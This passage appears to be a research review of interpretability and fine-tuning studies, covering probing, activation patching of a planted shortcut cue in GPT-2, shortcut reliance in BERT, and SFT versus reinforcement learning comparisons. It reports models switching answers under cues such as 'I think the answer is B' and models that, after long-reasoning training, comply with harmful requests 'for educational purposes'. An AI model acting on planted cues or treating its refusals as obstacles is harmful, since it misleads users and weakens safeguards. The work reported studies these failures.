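Before any deletion, BERT correctly predicted 94% of the words. Erasing information about part of speech lowered accuracy by 32 points, far more than random deletion did. Erasing information about where phrases start did not lower accuracy, although a probe could find those starts with 85% accuracy. But BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, and erasing them lowered accuracy by about a point when the researchers hid the word that BERT had to predict.

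*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out four conditions for concluding that a model uses a property. A probe must detect the property, removing it must lower performance, random removal must lower performance less, and restoring the property must bring performance close to its original level. The last condition helps rule out that the deletion removed something else that is only correlated with the property.

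Studies often delete only the direction that a probe has found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why this may not remove the information, using the example of a model that stores a value twice, as $h = (y, y)$. If the probe reads the first copy, deleting its direction leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can read the second. The deletion will make a model that uses the first copy fail even though the information is still there, but it won't affect a model that uses the second copy, even though that model depends on the information.

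In Jiang's experiments with small sequence models, one model tracked the nesting depth of brackets. Deleting the direction a probe used to read that depth lowered the model's accuracy by about a third, but a new probe could still read the depth perfectly. In a pre-trained model that tracked whether a string contained an odd number of ones, deleting one direction lowered accuracy by 0.02%, while repeated deletion destroyed nearly all of it. Even repeated deletion removes only information that a linear probe can find.

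In activation patching, another kind of intervention, researchers run a model on two versions of an input, copy one component's activations from one run into the other, and measure how much the answer changes. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used it to trace a planted cue in GPT-2. They trained the model to classify film reviews, about 0.3% of which contained an actor's name that always appeared with the same verdict. Inserting the misleading name in test reviews lowered average accuracy from 77% to 44%.

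Using patching, Eshuijs and colleagues traced much of this effect to the network's first feed-forward layer, which processes each word separately, and to a few attention heads near the output. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, and these ones picked up the name and pushed the model towards a verdict. In positive reviews, the name that went with negative verdicts lowered accuracy by 19.5 points compared with a neutral name. When the researchers kept the neutral name and patched in only the activations along this path, accuracy fell by 11.0 points. The path accounts for just over half of the effect, which is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than a probe that can detect the name.

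### Overlap shortcuts in BERT during fine-tuning

The challenge sets showed that BERT relies on word overlap after fine-tuning on MNLI. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Supervised and Unsupervised Probing of Shortcut Learning*, looked for when in training this starts. They fine-tuned the larger, 24-layer version of BERT on between 25 and 16,000 MNLI pairs. Then they trained probes on the vectors from layer 23, using pairs from MNLI and from HANS.

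An ordinary probe trains on labels, so it might learn the task from them instead of detecting what the model has learned. A second probe therefore trains without labels. It receives each sentence pair twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and looks for a direction that classifies one version as true and the other as false.

| Fine-tuning examples | Probe with labels: MNLI | Probe with labels: HANS | Probe without labels: MNLI | Probe without labels: HANS |
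|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 61% | just over 50% | just over 50% |
| 100 | 58% | 68% | 53% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 70% | 69% | 53% |
| 8,000 | 73% | 58% | 70% | 51% |
| 16,000 | 86% | 72% | 65% | 51% |
| 8,000 from MNLI, 8,000 from HANS | 83% | 83% | 84% | 65% |

With up to 1,000 training examples, the probe with labels did at least about as well on HANS as on MNLI. With 8,000 or more examples from MNLI alone, it did 14 to 15 points worse on HANS than on MNLI. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux interpret this gap as growing reliance on the overlap rules. The gap was largest in the last five layers, and adding HANS examples to the training data closed it.

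The fine-tuned model's own accuracy on HANS stayed close to 50%, even after 16,000 examples, when the probe reached 72%. This supports Delbari and Pilehvar's finding that BERT's vectors contain useful information that its classifier doesn't use. However, the probe without labels scored low, which complicates this because the probe with labels may have had to piece the answer together from scattered clues.

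The evidence about when the shortcut appears is weaker. Fine-tuning on MNLI should make the vectors more informative about MNLI pairs whatever rule the model learns, so a gap between the probes doesn't directly measure reliance on overlap. The HANS score also fell from 70% to 58% and then rose to 72%, and Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux could not fully explain the fall. The 65% for the probe without labels averages five runs that ranged from 52% to 88%. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux report that the shortcuts are absent before fine-tuning, but BERT's vectors at that stage barely support any rule for the task. DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, gave somewhat better evidence for this claim, with 68% on MNLI and 70% on HANS before any fine-tuning.

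### When the label and the shortcut share a direction

If a model's activations contain both the right answer and a shortcut, the relation between the two may matter more than the presence of either. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, trained one linear probe for the label and one for the shortcut at every layer. The measure of entanglement is the absolute cosine of the angle between the two probes' weight vectors, $w_c$ for the label and $w_s$ for the shortcut:

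$$|\cos(w_c, w_s)| = \left|\frac{w_c^\top w_s}{\lVert w_c\rVert\,\lVert w_s\rVert + \epsilon}\right|$$

A value of 0 means the directions are at right angles, so moving the activations along one leaves the other probe's estimate unchanged. A value of 1 means the probes use the same direction. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

Singh fine-tuned two small open models, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B, on film-review sentences with planted cues. In one experiment, negative sentences were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. In another, positive sentences included "Speaker 1:" and negative ones "Speaker 2:". A third experiment used MNLI sentence pairs chosen so that word overlap usually predicted the label.

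The models became less accurate on sentences without the capitalisation cue as the cue became more common in training. Llama's accuracy on ordinary sentences fell from 93.2% when no training sentences had the cue to 49.0% when 99% did. Gemma's fell from 91.8% to 60.2%. The label and capitalisation directions had a high cosine similarity in both models' later layers.

Singh then added a penalty to the training loss to discourage the model from aligning the two directions. The comparison method trained a first model, found the examples it got wrong and gave them five times the weight in a second round of training. All the models in the table were trained with the shortcut in 99% of examples and scored on test data in which it no longer helped.

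| Shortcut | Model | Ordinary training | With the penalty | With extra weight on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Llama | 69.6% | 79.6% | 67.9% |
| Capitals | Gemma | 61.2% | 71.2% | 62.7% |
| Speaker label | Llama | 86.0% | 85.8% | 88.1% |
| Speaker label | Gemma | 88.2% | 88.0% | 88.9% |
| Word overlap | Llama | 80.2% | 90.2% | 81.6% |
| Word overlap | Gemma | 81.3% | 91.3% | 81.6% |

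For capitals, the penalty reduced Llama's final cosine from 0.28 to 0.07. For the speaker label, the cosine was already below 0.01 in both models, and the penalty had no benefit. Singh concludes that a shortcut does harm when its direction aligns with the label's, and that this alignment matters more than whether a probe can detect the shortcut. Giving errors extra weight probably helped little with capitals because the first model made so few errors. Llama got only 7 of 10,000 training examples wrong.

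The idea is plausible, but these results support it only weakly. In the main experiments, Llama's accuracy fell by 30 points without the speaker label and by 15 without the overlap cue, so a shortcut that Singh presents as separate and harmless did more damage. In the plots of training, the cosines in Llama's later layers were also about as high for the speaker label as for word overlap. The film-review probes had about 2,000 weights but were trained on at most 100 sentences.

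The penalty's benefits also need an independent check. All four gains, across two models and two tasks, are exactly 10.0 points, which would be an unlikely coincidence. Singh describes the additional curves in the appendix as runs with other random seeds, but they are labeled "illustrative" in the figures.

### A baseline that changed the conclusion

Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar in recipes. The SFT data were 900 recipes that already used substitutes. GRPO rewarded the model for the share of the five ingredients it left out. Each method raised the share of dishes for which the model would use none of the five from 4% to about 90%, though neither included a statement of the rule.

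The models had learned a broader rule than "don't cook with these ingredients". When Agarwal asked what a professional chef would traditionally use, the original model named at least one of the five ingredients for 93% of dishes. That fell to 36% after SFT and 14% after GRPO. Both results suggest that training mostly suppressed the ingredients' names, which fits the training data as well as the narrower rule does.

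Agarwal then trained probes to predict, from the activations at the end of the prompt, which of the five ingredients a recipe would leave out. The best probe was right 83.8% of the time. Always guessing "left out", the most common outcome overall, would be right 65.0% of the time, so the probe seems to improve on that guess by 18.8 percentage points.

But the recipes left out some ingredients far more often than others, with heavy cream missing 94% of the time and garlic only 19%. A predictor that ignores the activations and always gives each ingredient's most common outcome is right 77.4% of the time. The probe beats this baseline by only 6.4 points, and nearly all of that gain comes from soy sauce and sugar. Even that gain may come from detecting the cuisine rather than the constraint, because a Scandinavian salmon dish wouldn't contain soy sauce anyway. The model's own statement of which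 ingredients it would use predicted its recipes better than any probe, with 87.8% accuracy.

The labels also suggest that the probe may not have tested a model that had learned the constraint. They put garlic in 81% of the recipes, but a model that leaves out all five ingredients about 90% of the time could use garlic in at most about 10%. The figures look more like those for ordinary recipes.

### Nine training recipes from one model

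A prompt can contradict what a model learned in pre-training, for instance by placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, studied how training changes whether a model follows the prompt or its memory. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, in nine ways. They then tested it on 1,089 facts from the CounterFact dataset that it had answered correctly from memory before this training, placing a false version of each fact in the prompt.

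The score is the percentage of answers that follow the prompt, counting only answers that clearly follow either the prompt or memory. The starting model scored 55.8%. The table gives gains in percentage points.

| Method | Training data or reward | Gain in one run | Average of four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Reward for the right answer | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| GRPO | Same reward, with a prompt stressing the evidence | 3.6 | 1.7 |
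| GRPO | Extra reward for correct citations | 0.4 | – |
| GRPO | Extra reward if the passage makes the answer more likely | 1.8 | – |
| GRPO | Reward for the false answer in the passage | 0.8 | – |
| SFT | No conflicts between passage and memory | 2.5 | – |
| SFT | Mixture of conflicting, ordinary and irrelevant passages | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| SFT | 78% conflicts | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| DPO | 4,500 preference pairs from ConFiQA | 8.7 | 9.2 |

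GRPO hardly changed whether the model answered from the prompt or from memory, although it did improve what it rewarded. Rewarding right answers raised the score on ordinary questions, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 44.2 to 56.3. Only one of the five rewards directly targeted conflicts between prompt and memory. In addition, 61% of the training prompts gave GRPO no training signal because all the sampled answers received the same reward. Gupta and Gupta tried starting with 200 SFT examples, which made the passage's answer appear more often among the samples. But the share of prompts without a signal stayed at about 62%, and GRPO added only another 0.1 points.

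DPO's gains depend heavily on the test. On new questions from ConFiQA, the dataset that supplied DPO's training pairs, the same 1.5-billion-parameter model's score rose from 58.6% to 96.4%. Across five models from three families, the gains on ConFiQA ranged from 36 to 60 points. The average gain was 9 points on CounterFact and about 3 on FaithEval, a multiple-choice test.

ConFiQA provides a passage and a question in a chat, while the CounterFact test puts one false sentence before an unfinished one. A model could do almost perfectly on ConFiQA by learning to copy answers from passages in that format, without learning much about when to rely on a prompt over memory. The CounterFact result shows that some of the change carries over to a different format. After DPO, some scores on ordinary questions also fell, including by 9.5 points for a Llama model.

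### The same heads and the same direction

To see what had changed inside the model, Gupta and Gupta switched off each of its 336 attention heads in turn and measured the effect on answers to conflicting prompts. They repeated this for six of the nine recipes. In every case, the eight most important heads included at least seven of the starting model's top eight. None of the starting model's top eight were among the eight most important heads for a task that required recalling facts from memory.

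Removing all eight heads together changed the model's choice in 84% of the conflicts but in under 1% of the recall questions, so these heads matter for this task in particular. The overlap was just as high after GRPO, which hardly changed behaviour, as after DPO. The overlap shows that training left the important heads in place, but it doesn't by itself explain the gains.

The second test used a direction that they had calculated before any of the training. They took the starting model's activations at layer 21 of 28, averaged them separately over prompts where the model followed the passage and prompts where it followed memory, and subtracted:

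$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{passage}} - \bar{h}_{\text{memory}}$$

Adding a multiple of $d$ to the activations should make the model follow the passage more often, and subtracting it should have the opposite effect. The experiment compared each change with one of the same size in a random direction, using ConFiQA questions that the model could answer from memory. The scores below are the share of all answers that followed only the passage.

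| Model | Change | With $d$ | With a random direction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Add, strength 20 | 56.9% | 46.0% | +10.9 |
| After DPO | Subtract, strength 50 | 42.5% | 70.1% | −27.6 |
| After SFT with 78% conflicts | Subtract, strength 50 | 26.7% | 67.2% | −40.5 |

With its activations unchanged, the starting model scored 46.7% on its 137 questions, and the DPO model scored 75.9% on them. Adding $d$ at strength 20 closed 35% of this gap without any training. It helped on 10% of the questions, hurt on none and left general test scores almost unchanged. Strength 30 closed 40% of the gap, but it shifted the model's output probabilities past the limit Gupta and Gupta had adopted. A prompt that presented the passage as somebody's opinion did nearly as well, at 55.5%.

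The subtractions are harder to interpret. They pushed both trained models below the starting model's 46.7%, so they did more than undo the training. Subtracting $d$ would probably make the starting model follow passages less often too. The result shows that the trained models still depend on this direction, but it doesn't show that training worked by strengthening it. At strength 50, the subtracted vector was about half the average length of the model's activation vectors. It left 41% of answers not clearly following either source, compared with 27% for a random direction.

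Changes during DPO fit the idea better, because the model's behaviour changed a great deal while the direction hardly moved. The score on ConFiQA had already reached 93% after 160 of 800 steps. Gupta and Gupta recalculated the direction at five points in training, and its cosine with the original never fell below 0.968.

The results also depended on the layer and the scoring method. In the Llama model, subtracting the direction lowered the score by 19.6 points at layer 15 but only 1.8 at layer 21. In another test, the estimated effect was 4 points when the calculation excluded unclear answers and 16 when it kept the set of questions fixed. Scoring was based on searching the text for the two answers. It agreed only moderately with scoring by a language model, although that model's scores also showed large gains from DPO.

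These experiments cover one kind of behaviour in models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The recipes differ in data and amount of training as well as objective. For example, most GRPO runs used questions without conflicts, while DPO used thousands of pairs about conflicts. So the comparison can't show that DPO is better than GRPO at teaching a model to use evidence, and Gupta and Gupta cite other work in which reinforcement learning improved evidence use when the reward targeted it. Their starting model had already been instruction-tuned, so the mechanism may not come from pre-training alone.

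### If training strengthens what was already there

Mechanism reuse is the idea that fine-tuning mostly changes when and how strongly a model uses mechanisms it already has. If this is right, a higher score after training doesn't show that training taught the model the intended rule. The model may have been able to follow the rule before training, and prompting it or adding a direction to its activations may produce part of the same gain.

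Models can also reuse the same components for shortcuts. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied models that give up a correct answer when the prompt contains a cue such as "I think the answer is B". They used four kinds of cue, including a false earlier answer attributed to the model and an irrelevant fact about a wrong option. In three models, resetting eight attention heads to the activations they had without the cue reversed 69–92% of the switched answers. Resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%.

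The pre-trained models already followed such cues in plain text. In chat format, Llama's pre-trained version rarely did, partly because it answered few questions correctly to begin with. Fine-tuning it on about 200 ordinary assistant examples made it follow cues at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. None of the 200 examples contained a cue, so they gave the model no reason to learn this shortcut. Learning to work as a chat assistant was enough to make it use a shortcut it already had.

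Gupta and colleagues found that a final stage of reinforcement learning after DPO made the shortcut stronger, with cues having more effect in 12 of 13 tests. In two of the model families, they swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between the versions from before and after this stage. For cues like "I think the answer is B", this moved each version 61–73% of the way towards the other. Swapping a random set of layers as a control sometimes had a similar effect in one family, apparently because the set included a layer with an important head. A second random set that avoided such layers had little effect. These results are for multiple-choice questions, and the same heads played only a modest role in free-form answers.

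A pre-trained model may therefore contain both the intended rule and several shortcuts. One example of a shortcut is the computation researchers have found in a reranker that resembles BM25, a standard word-matching formula. Fine-tuning then affects which of them controls the answer on a given kind of input. This would explain why BERT can fail on HANS while its vectors contain useful information, and why DPO can change a model's answers greatly on ConFiQA but much less elsewhere. It also means that any study of what a training method teaches needs the starting model as a control.

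Fine-tuning can teach a model something new even when it reuses existing parts. GPT-2 probably didn't connect an arbitrarily chosen actor with bad reviews until Eshuijs and colleagues planted the connection, even if the attention heads that came to use it already existed. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that fine-tuning can add a feature that was absent from pre-training while preserving the old ones. The proof covers a very simple kind of network, but it shows that fine-tuning doesn't always just reuse existing features. Searching a fine-tuned model for heads and directions found before fine-tuning is also a poor way to discover new mechanisms, which could lie in parts of the model that the search never examined.

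## Controlled comparisons of training methods

In an experiment from early 2025, models trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) failed when the rules of a task changed after training. That experiment is a major reason many researchers think SFT teaches a model to reproduce its training examples, while reinforcement learning teaches it the rule behind them. Later studies found the same failures after SFT, but attributed much of the problem to prompts that never varied, training answers without reasoning, and the length of training.

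### A card game with a changed rule

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained Llama-3.2-Vision, an open model with 11 billion parameters, on two tasks and changed the rules for the test. In a card game, the model receives four playing cards and has to write an equation that uses each number once and equals 24. The prompt states what the face cards are worth. Jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where every hand contained at least one of them. In a navigation task, the model follows written directions through city streets, choosing an action at each step. It turned towards compass points such as "northeast" during training and had to use relative turns such as "slightly left" in the test.

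In both tasks, the model is meant to follow the prompt. A model that always counts a king as 10 gives the same answers in training as one that follows the prompt, so only testing with the changed rule can distinguish them.

Every main run began with some SFT, because the original model's output was too rambling for reinforcement learning to get useful rewards from it. One copy of this shared checkpoint then continued with SFT on correct answers, and another with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm older than GRPO that trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. During reinforcement learning and in the tests, the model received automatic feedback when an answer was wrong and could try again, up to five times in the card game. The table shows accuracy under the changed rules after equal amounts of computation.

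| Task | Shared checkpoint | After reinforcement learning | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation as text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation with images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The navigation scores count single steps. With images, neither method completed more than 1% of whole routes under the changed rule.

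More SFT clearly hurt performance, most of all in navigation, where the model went from mostly right to almost always wrong. Reinforcement learning had a smaller benefit, adding three or four points in the card game, where the model still failed about 85% of the hands. The contrast in the paper's title therefore comes more from the harm done by SFT than from the gains from reinforcement learning.

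Chu and colleagues also changed the visual input while keeping the rules the same. They trained the model on black suits and tested it on red ones. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on red suits from 23.6% to 41.2%, while SFT lowered it to 13.7%. They also trained the model to navigate routes in New York and tested it on 18 routes in nine cities. Reinforcement learning raised the score from 16.7% (3 routes) to 77.8% (14 routes), while SFT lowered it to 11.1% (2 routes), a drop of only one route.

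Reinforcement learning also made the model better at reading the cards, while more SFT made it worse. The reward penalized misreadings, so reinforcement learning trained this skill directly. SFT may also have gone poorly on this version of the game. Even with the familiar rule, it never got beyond about 30%, although Chu and colleagues tried ten more configurations.

### What equal computation left unequal

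Chu and colleagues matched the starting checkpoint, the training rule and the estimated computation. They did not match the amount of training text. Reinforcement learning spends much of its computation on generating answers, and for a model with $N$ parameters they estimate $6N$ operations per token of training and $2N$ per token generated. In the card game, they put the number of generated tokens at about six for each token of training. If $D_{\text{SFT}}$ and $D_{\text{RL}}$ are the numbers of training tokens after the shared checkpoint, equal computation means

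$$6N D_{\text{SFT}} = 6N D_{\text{RL}} + 2N\,(6 D_{\text{RL}}), \qquad \text{so} \qquad D_{\text{SFT}} = 3 D_{\text{RL}}$$

The SFT copy therefore trained on three times as many tokens, all following the old rule. If longer SFT does more damage, this way of matching makes SFT look worse than matching by token count would.

The two copies also differed in the feedback included in their training. SFT used single correct answers, while reinforcement learning included failed attempts and the program's comments on them. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy under the changed card rule by 0.48 points with one round of checking and by 5.99 points with ten, so part of the benefit may be a skill at using feedback. Chu and colleagues tried to rule this out by giving SFT examples that contained errors and the program's comments, and accuracy under the changed rule still fell. They conclude that SFT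 itself, not its data, causes memorisation.

An example prompt for the card game in the paper's appendix contains a contradiction. Face cards count as 11, 12 and 13 in its rules, but as 10 in its description of the output format. This may be a mistake in the figure. If the real test prompts contained the same contradiction, a model that kept counting face cards as 10 was following one of two conflicting instructions.

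### Instructions that never varied

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) dispute the conclusion that SFT itself causes poor generalization. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The Sokoban training examples always used the words up, down, left and right for the moves. After SFT on the correct moves alone, Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of new puzzles that used the same words. When the prompt renamed the moves 1, 2, 3 and 4, it solved none.

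To find out why, Lin and colleagues built a version of the test whose instructions called for numbers but whose scoring program accepted only the old words. The model scored 93% on this version, so it could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the line that named the moves. Llama-3.1-8B behaved the same way in both games. In the card game, it scored 0% when face cards counted as 5, but 68% when the prompt gave their value as 5 and the program still counted them as 10.

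The theory of gradient descent would predict this, because "use the names in the prompt" and "use the word up" fit every training example equally well. Lin and colleagues therefore changed the examples so that fixed rules like the second would no longer fit them all. In each Sokoban example, they replaced the names of the four moves with random words and explained those words in the prompt, and in the card game they varied the values of the face cards. In a second change, they replaced the bare answers with answers that began with reasoning. The table gives the results for Qwen.

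| Training | Sokoban, usual words | Sokoban, numbered moves | Face cards worth 10 | Face cards worth 5 | Face cards worth 11, 12 and 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98% | 0% | 61% | 23% | 6% |
| SFT, answers only, varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 78% | 71% | 7% |
| SFT with reasoning | 100% | 80% | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| SFT with reasoning, varied prompts | 100% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 89% |
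| GRPO | 90% | 69% | 93% | 80% | 80% |

Varying the prompts nearly solved the problem in Sokoban without changing the training method. This is strong evidence against the claim that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can only teach models to memorise.

The card game results support the explanation less well. Lin and colleagues say that varied prompts resolve the failures Chu and colleagues reported, but varied prompts alone achieved almost nothing on the test that Chu and colleagues used (last column). None of the varied training prompts made a card worth more than 10, so in this test the model has to follow a new instruction and also do arithmetic with larger numbers than it has practised. The results for face cards worth 5 show that varied prompts help with new instructions, but only reasoning helped with the larger numbers.

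However, Lin and colleagues took the reasoning from Qwen3-8B after training that model on the same two games with reinforcement learning. They sampled 16 responses to each question and kept the correct ones. So in the most successful SFT runs, models learned to imitate one that had already learned to play through reinforcement learning. These runs show that SFT can pass on a general procedure, but not that a model would have learned one from SFT without reinforcement learning somewhere in the process.

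The comparison with GRPO is also uneven. The results include no GRPO run with varied prompts, so the gap between 98% and 69% on numbered moves may come from the training data rather than the method. In Sokoban, Llama scored only 43% after GRPO even with the usual words, compared with 99% after SFT with reasoning, which suggests that reinforcement learning had barely worked there. For each method, Lin and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the best average on the same tests they report. GRPO still did better on one of the harder tests, which used hands of five cards instead of four. Llama solved 37% of these hands after GRPO and 23% after the best SFT recipe.

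Another theory is that reinforcement learning generalises better because it changes the model less. Lin and colleagues tested a version of this by adding a penalty to SFT for large changes to the weights or output probabilities. SFT with the penalty did better than ordinary answer-only SFT, but varying the prompts helped more with renamed instructions.

### When to stop training

The length of SFT also matters, although two studies found opposite patterns. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025) tracked accuracy on the text version of the card game during training, using the same rule change as Chu and colleagues. Llama's accuracy under the changed rule peaked at 17.5% early in SFT and fell to 9.0% by the end, while its accuracy under the training rule kept rising. PPO then raised accuracy under the changed rule to 15.4%, recovering about three-quarters of the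 loss, not the 85% that the paper reports. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 19.7% to 17.1% during SFT and returned to 19.7% after PPO.

Jin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly restores abilities that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has damaged, and does not create new ones. They matched nothing between the two methods, because PPO, the reinforcement learning method, started where SFT ended. Their study can therefore show what happens when one follows the other, but not which is better. All the scores are consistent with a test set of 234 hands, and if that was its size, Qwen's whole loss and recovery amounts to only six hands. The paper's text also still contains editing notes.

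In the original experiment, Chu and colleagues started reinforcement learning from an SFT checkpoint, so some of the gains may have come from restoring accuracy lost during SFT. Both groups also found that when SFT had gone on too long, reinforcement learning could no longer restore accuracy under the changed rule.

Training does not seem to have erased the lost ability. Jin and colleagues split each weight matrix into directions and the strength of the matrix's action along each. Training hardly changed the strengths but rotated the directions. When they restored the earlier directions for the strongest fifth of them, the model recovered 70–80% of its accuracy under the changed rule.

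Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that accuracy outside the training task first fell and then rose during fine-tuning. They started with a version of Qwen3-14B that had no instruction tuning and trained it on 20,480 maths problems with long solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. A program had checked the final answers. They tested the model on both maths and other subjects.

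| Training steps | Maths | Programming | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8% | 37.5% | 41.8% | 64.2% |
| 20 | 68.2% | 14.8% | 28.3% | 36.1% |
| 80 (one pass through the data) | 91.3% | 43.3% | 49.0% | 59.6% |
| 640 (eight passes) | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |

The effect of SFT on maths on the model's other abilities depended on how long training lasted. After 20 steps, those abilities were worse. After one pass through the data, the model still followed instructions worse than it had before training, but after eight passes it was better at all four non-maths abilities tested. Three runs with different random seeds gave similar results.

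Accuracy fell early in training because the model learned to write long solutions before it learned to make progress on the problems. Within 20 steps, the average solution to a maths problem grew from about 1,000 tokens to 23,000. Solutions then shrank to about 5,000 tokens as accuracy recovered.

Repeating training problems helped, though it might be expected to encourage memorisation. Ren and colleagues compared eight passes over 2,500 problems with one pass over 20,000, using the same number of steps and the same batch size. The model scored 59.9% in science after training on the repeated small set and 46.8% after training on the large one. Clear overfitting appeared mainly when they doubled the learning rate, held it constant and trained for 16 passes. Some scores outside maths also fell late in training when they held the usual rate constant for 16 passes.

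The two patterns are probably compatible. Jin and colleagues trained models on a single game in which a king's value never changed, then tested them with a different value, so each further training step strengthened a habit that lowered test scores. Ren and colleagues trained models on varied problems with full solutions, and nothing in the science or programming tests contradicted what those solutions had taught. Longer SFT seems to strengthen whatever the examples have in common, whether that is a fixed value for a king or a habit of checking work.

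Ren and colleagues found further support for this when they trained the same model on long solutions to Countdown, an arithmetic game much like the card game, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Its accuracy rose from 14.7% to 41.7% on a set of hard competition problems and from 37.5% to 43.8% in programming. After SFT on real maths problems whose solutions lacked the long exploratory reasoning, the model reached only 17.0% on the competition problems. Countdown involves hardly any mathematical knowledge, so the model must mostly have carried over the procedure of trying something, checking it and going back.

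The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or nothing from the maths data. In one solution it repeated "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it ran out of space. It had learned to imitate the wording of a check without checking anything. Here, whether a model learned the procedure or only a shortcut depended on the model rather than on the training method or the data.

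After training on long solutions, the larger models also complied with more harmful requests, often after justifying it with phrases such as "for educational purposes". Such reasoning appeared in 67.3% of the 14-billion-parameter model's responses to harmful requests, compared with 6.3% before training and 31.0% after training on the same problems without the long reasoning. Ren and colleagues suspect that the model learned to persist through obstacles and came to treat its own refusals as obstacles.

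### The same questions for both methods

Ren and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO, using the same starting model, question pool, batch size, maximum response length and number of weight updates as for SFT. SFT did better than GRPO on all five reasoning tests, which covered maths, programming, science and general knowledge. Results on other abilities were mixed.

They don't claim that SFT is better in general. Total computation differed, and GRPO depends heavily on how developers set up the reward. The training information also differed, even though the questions were the same. SFT used worked solutions from a larger model, whereas under GRPO the model had to find its own solutions, guided only by a score. Anyone who can get good solutions from a stronger model has a reason to use them, but the comparison doesn't show which method would teach a model more from the same information.

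*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) addressed that question more directly by removing the teacher. It compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), in which a model writes many answers, a program discards the wrong ones, and SFT trains the model on the rest. Both methods therefore train on the model's own attempts, checked by the same program.

Each problem required a chain of operations on a range of whole numbers, for example taking the numbers from 10 to 60 that are divisible by 7, adding 3 to each and summing the results. Chaudhry trained a Qwen3-4B model that had not been instruction-tuned on up to 100 such problems, with three runs for each combination of method and problem set. The main comparison used 73 problems that the starting model solved in at least one but not all of eight attempts. The out-of-distribution test used ranges of up to 1,000 numbers and six to eight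 steps, compared with at most five steps in training. Brackets show 95% intervals in percentage points.

| Training problems | RFT | GRPO | GRPO's lead in distribution | GRPO's lead out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73 selected | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 (6.7 to 15.1) | 3.0 (−2.5 to 8.5) |
| 100 easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 (4.8 to 12.1) | 8.3 (3.7 to 13.0) |
| 100 mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 (4.8 to 13.7) | 3.5 (−2.0 to 9.0) |

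GRPO clearly outperforms RFT on new problems of the familiar kind. Poor tuning of RFT is an unlikely explanation, since Chaudhry used 27 trial runs to tune RFT and none for GRPO. The program's reward also matters, because accuracy fell to 47.7%, well below the starting model's 67.3%, when the program assigned rewards at random.

In the main comparison, GRPO and RFT used the same problems, but GRPO had 19,200 sampled answers and RFT had 14,016. In the comparisons on the easy and mixed sets, both methods used the same problems and the same number of sampled answers, and GRPO's lead was nearly as large. However, Chaudhry added those two comparisons only after seeing the first test results. The two methods never had the same number of training tokens or weight updates in any comparison.

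The out-of-distribution lead of 3.0 points is compatible with no difference. The lead of 8.3 points after training on easy problems seems better supported, since its interval excludes zero, but Chaudhry draws no conclusion from it either. The test stopped every answer at 4,352 tokens and counted unfinished ones as wrong. After training on easy problems, the limit cut off 26% of GRPO's answers and 10.5% of RFT's. If all of RFT's unfinished answers had been right and none of GRPO's, GRPO's lead would have disappeared.

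Longer chains and larger ranges test whether a skill holds up on harder problems. Unlike a changed rule, they don't create cases where a known shortcut gives the wrong answer, so even a clear lead for GRPO would not prove that it had learned the rule while RFT had learned a shortcut.

### What the lead consists of

The starting model scored about as well as the RFT models, so GRPO's lead over RFT is about equal to its gain over the starting model. Most of that gain came from hard problems. After training on the mixed set, the GRPO model solved 58% of the hard test problems, up from 29% for the starting model. RFT had few answers to hard problems to train on, because it kept only correct answers and the model rarely produced any for those problems. Of the 7,961 answers it kept from the mixed set, 595 were to hard problems.

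GRPO may not have taught the model to solve anything new, though. With 64 attempts at each of 100 test problems, the starting model solved 98% at least once, and the GRPO models about 96%. Training made the model regularly solve problems it had previously solved only occasionally. This fits the evidence from studies of models' internals that fine-tuning often changes when a model uses a mechanism it already has.

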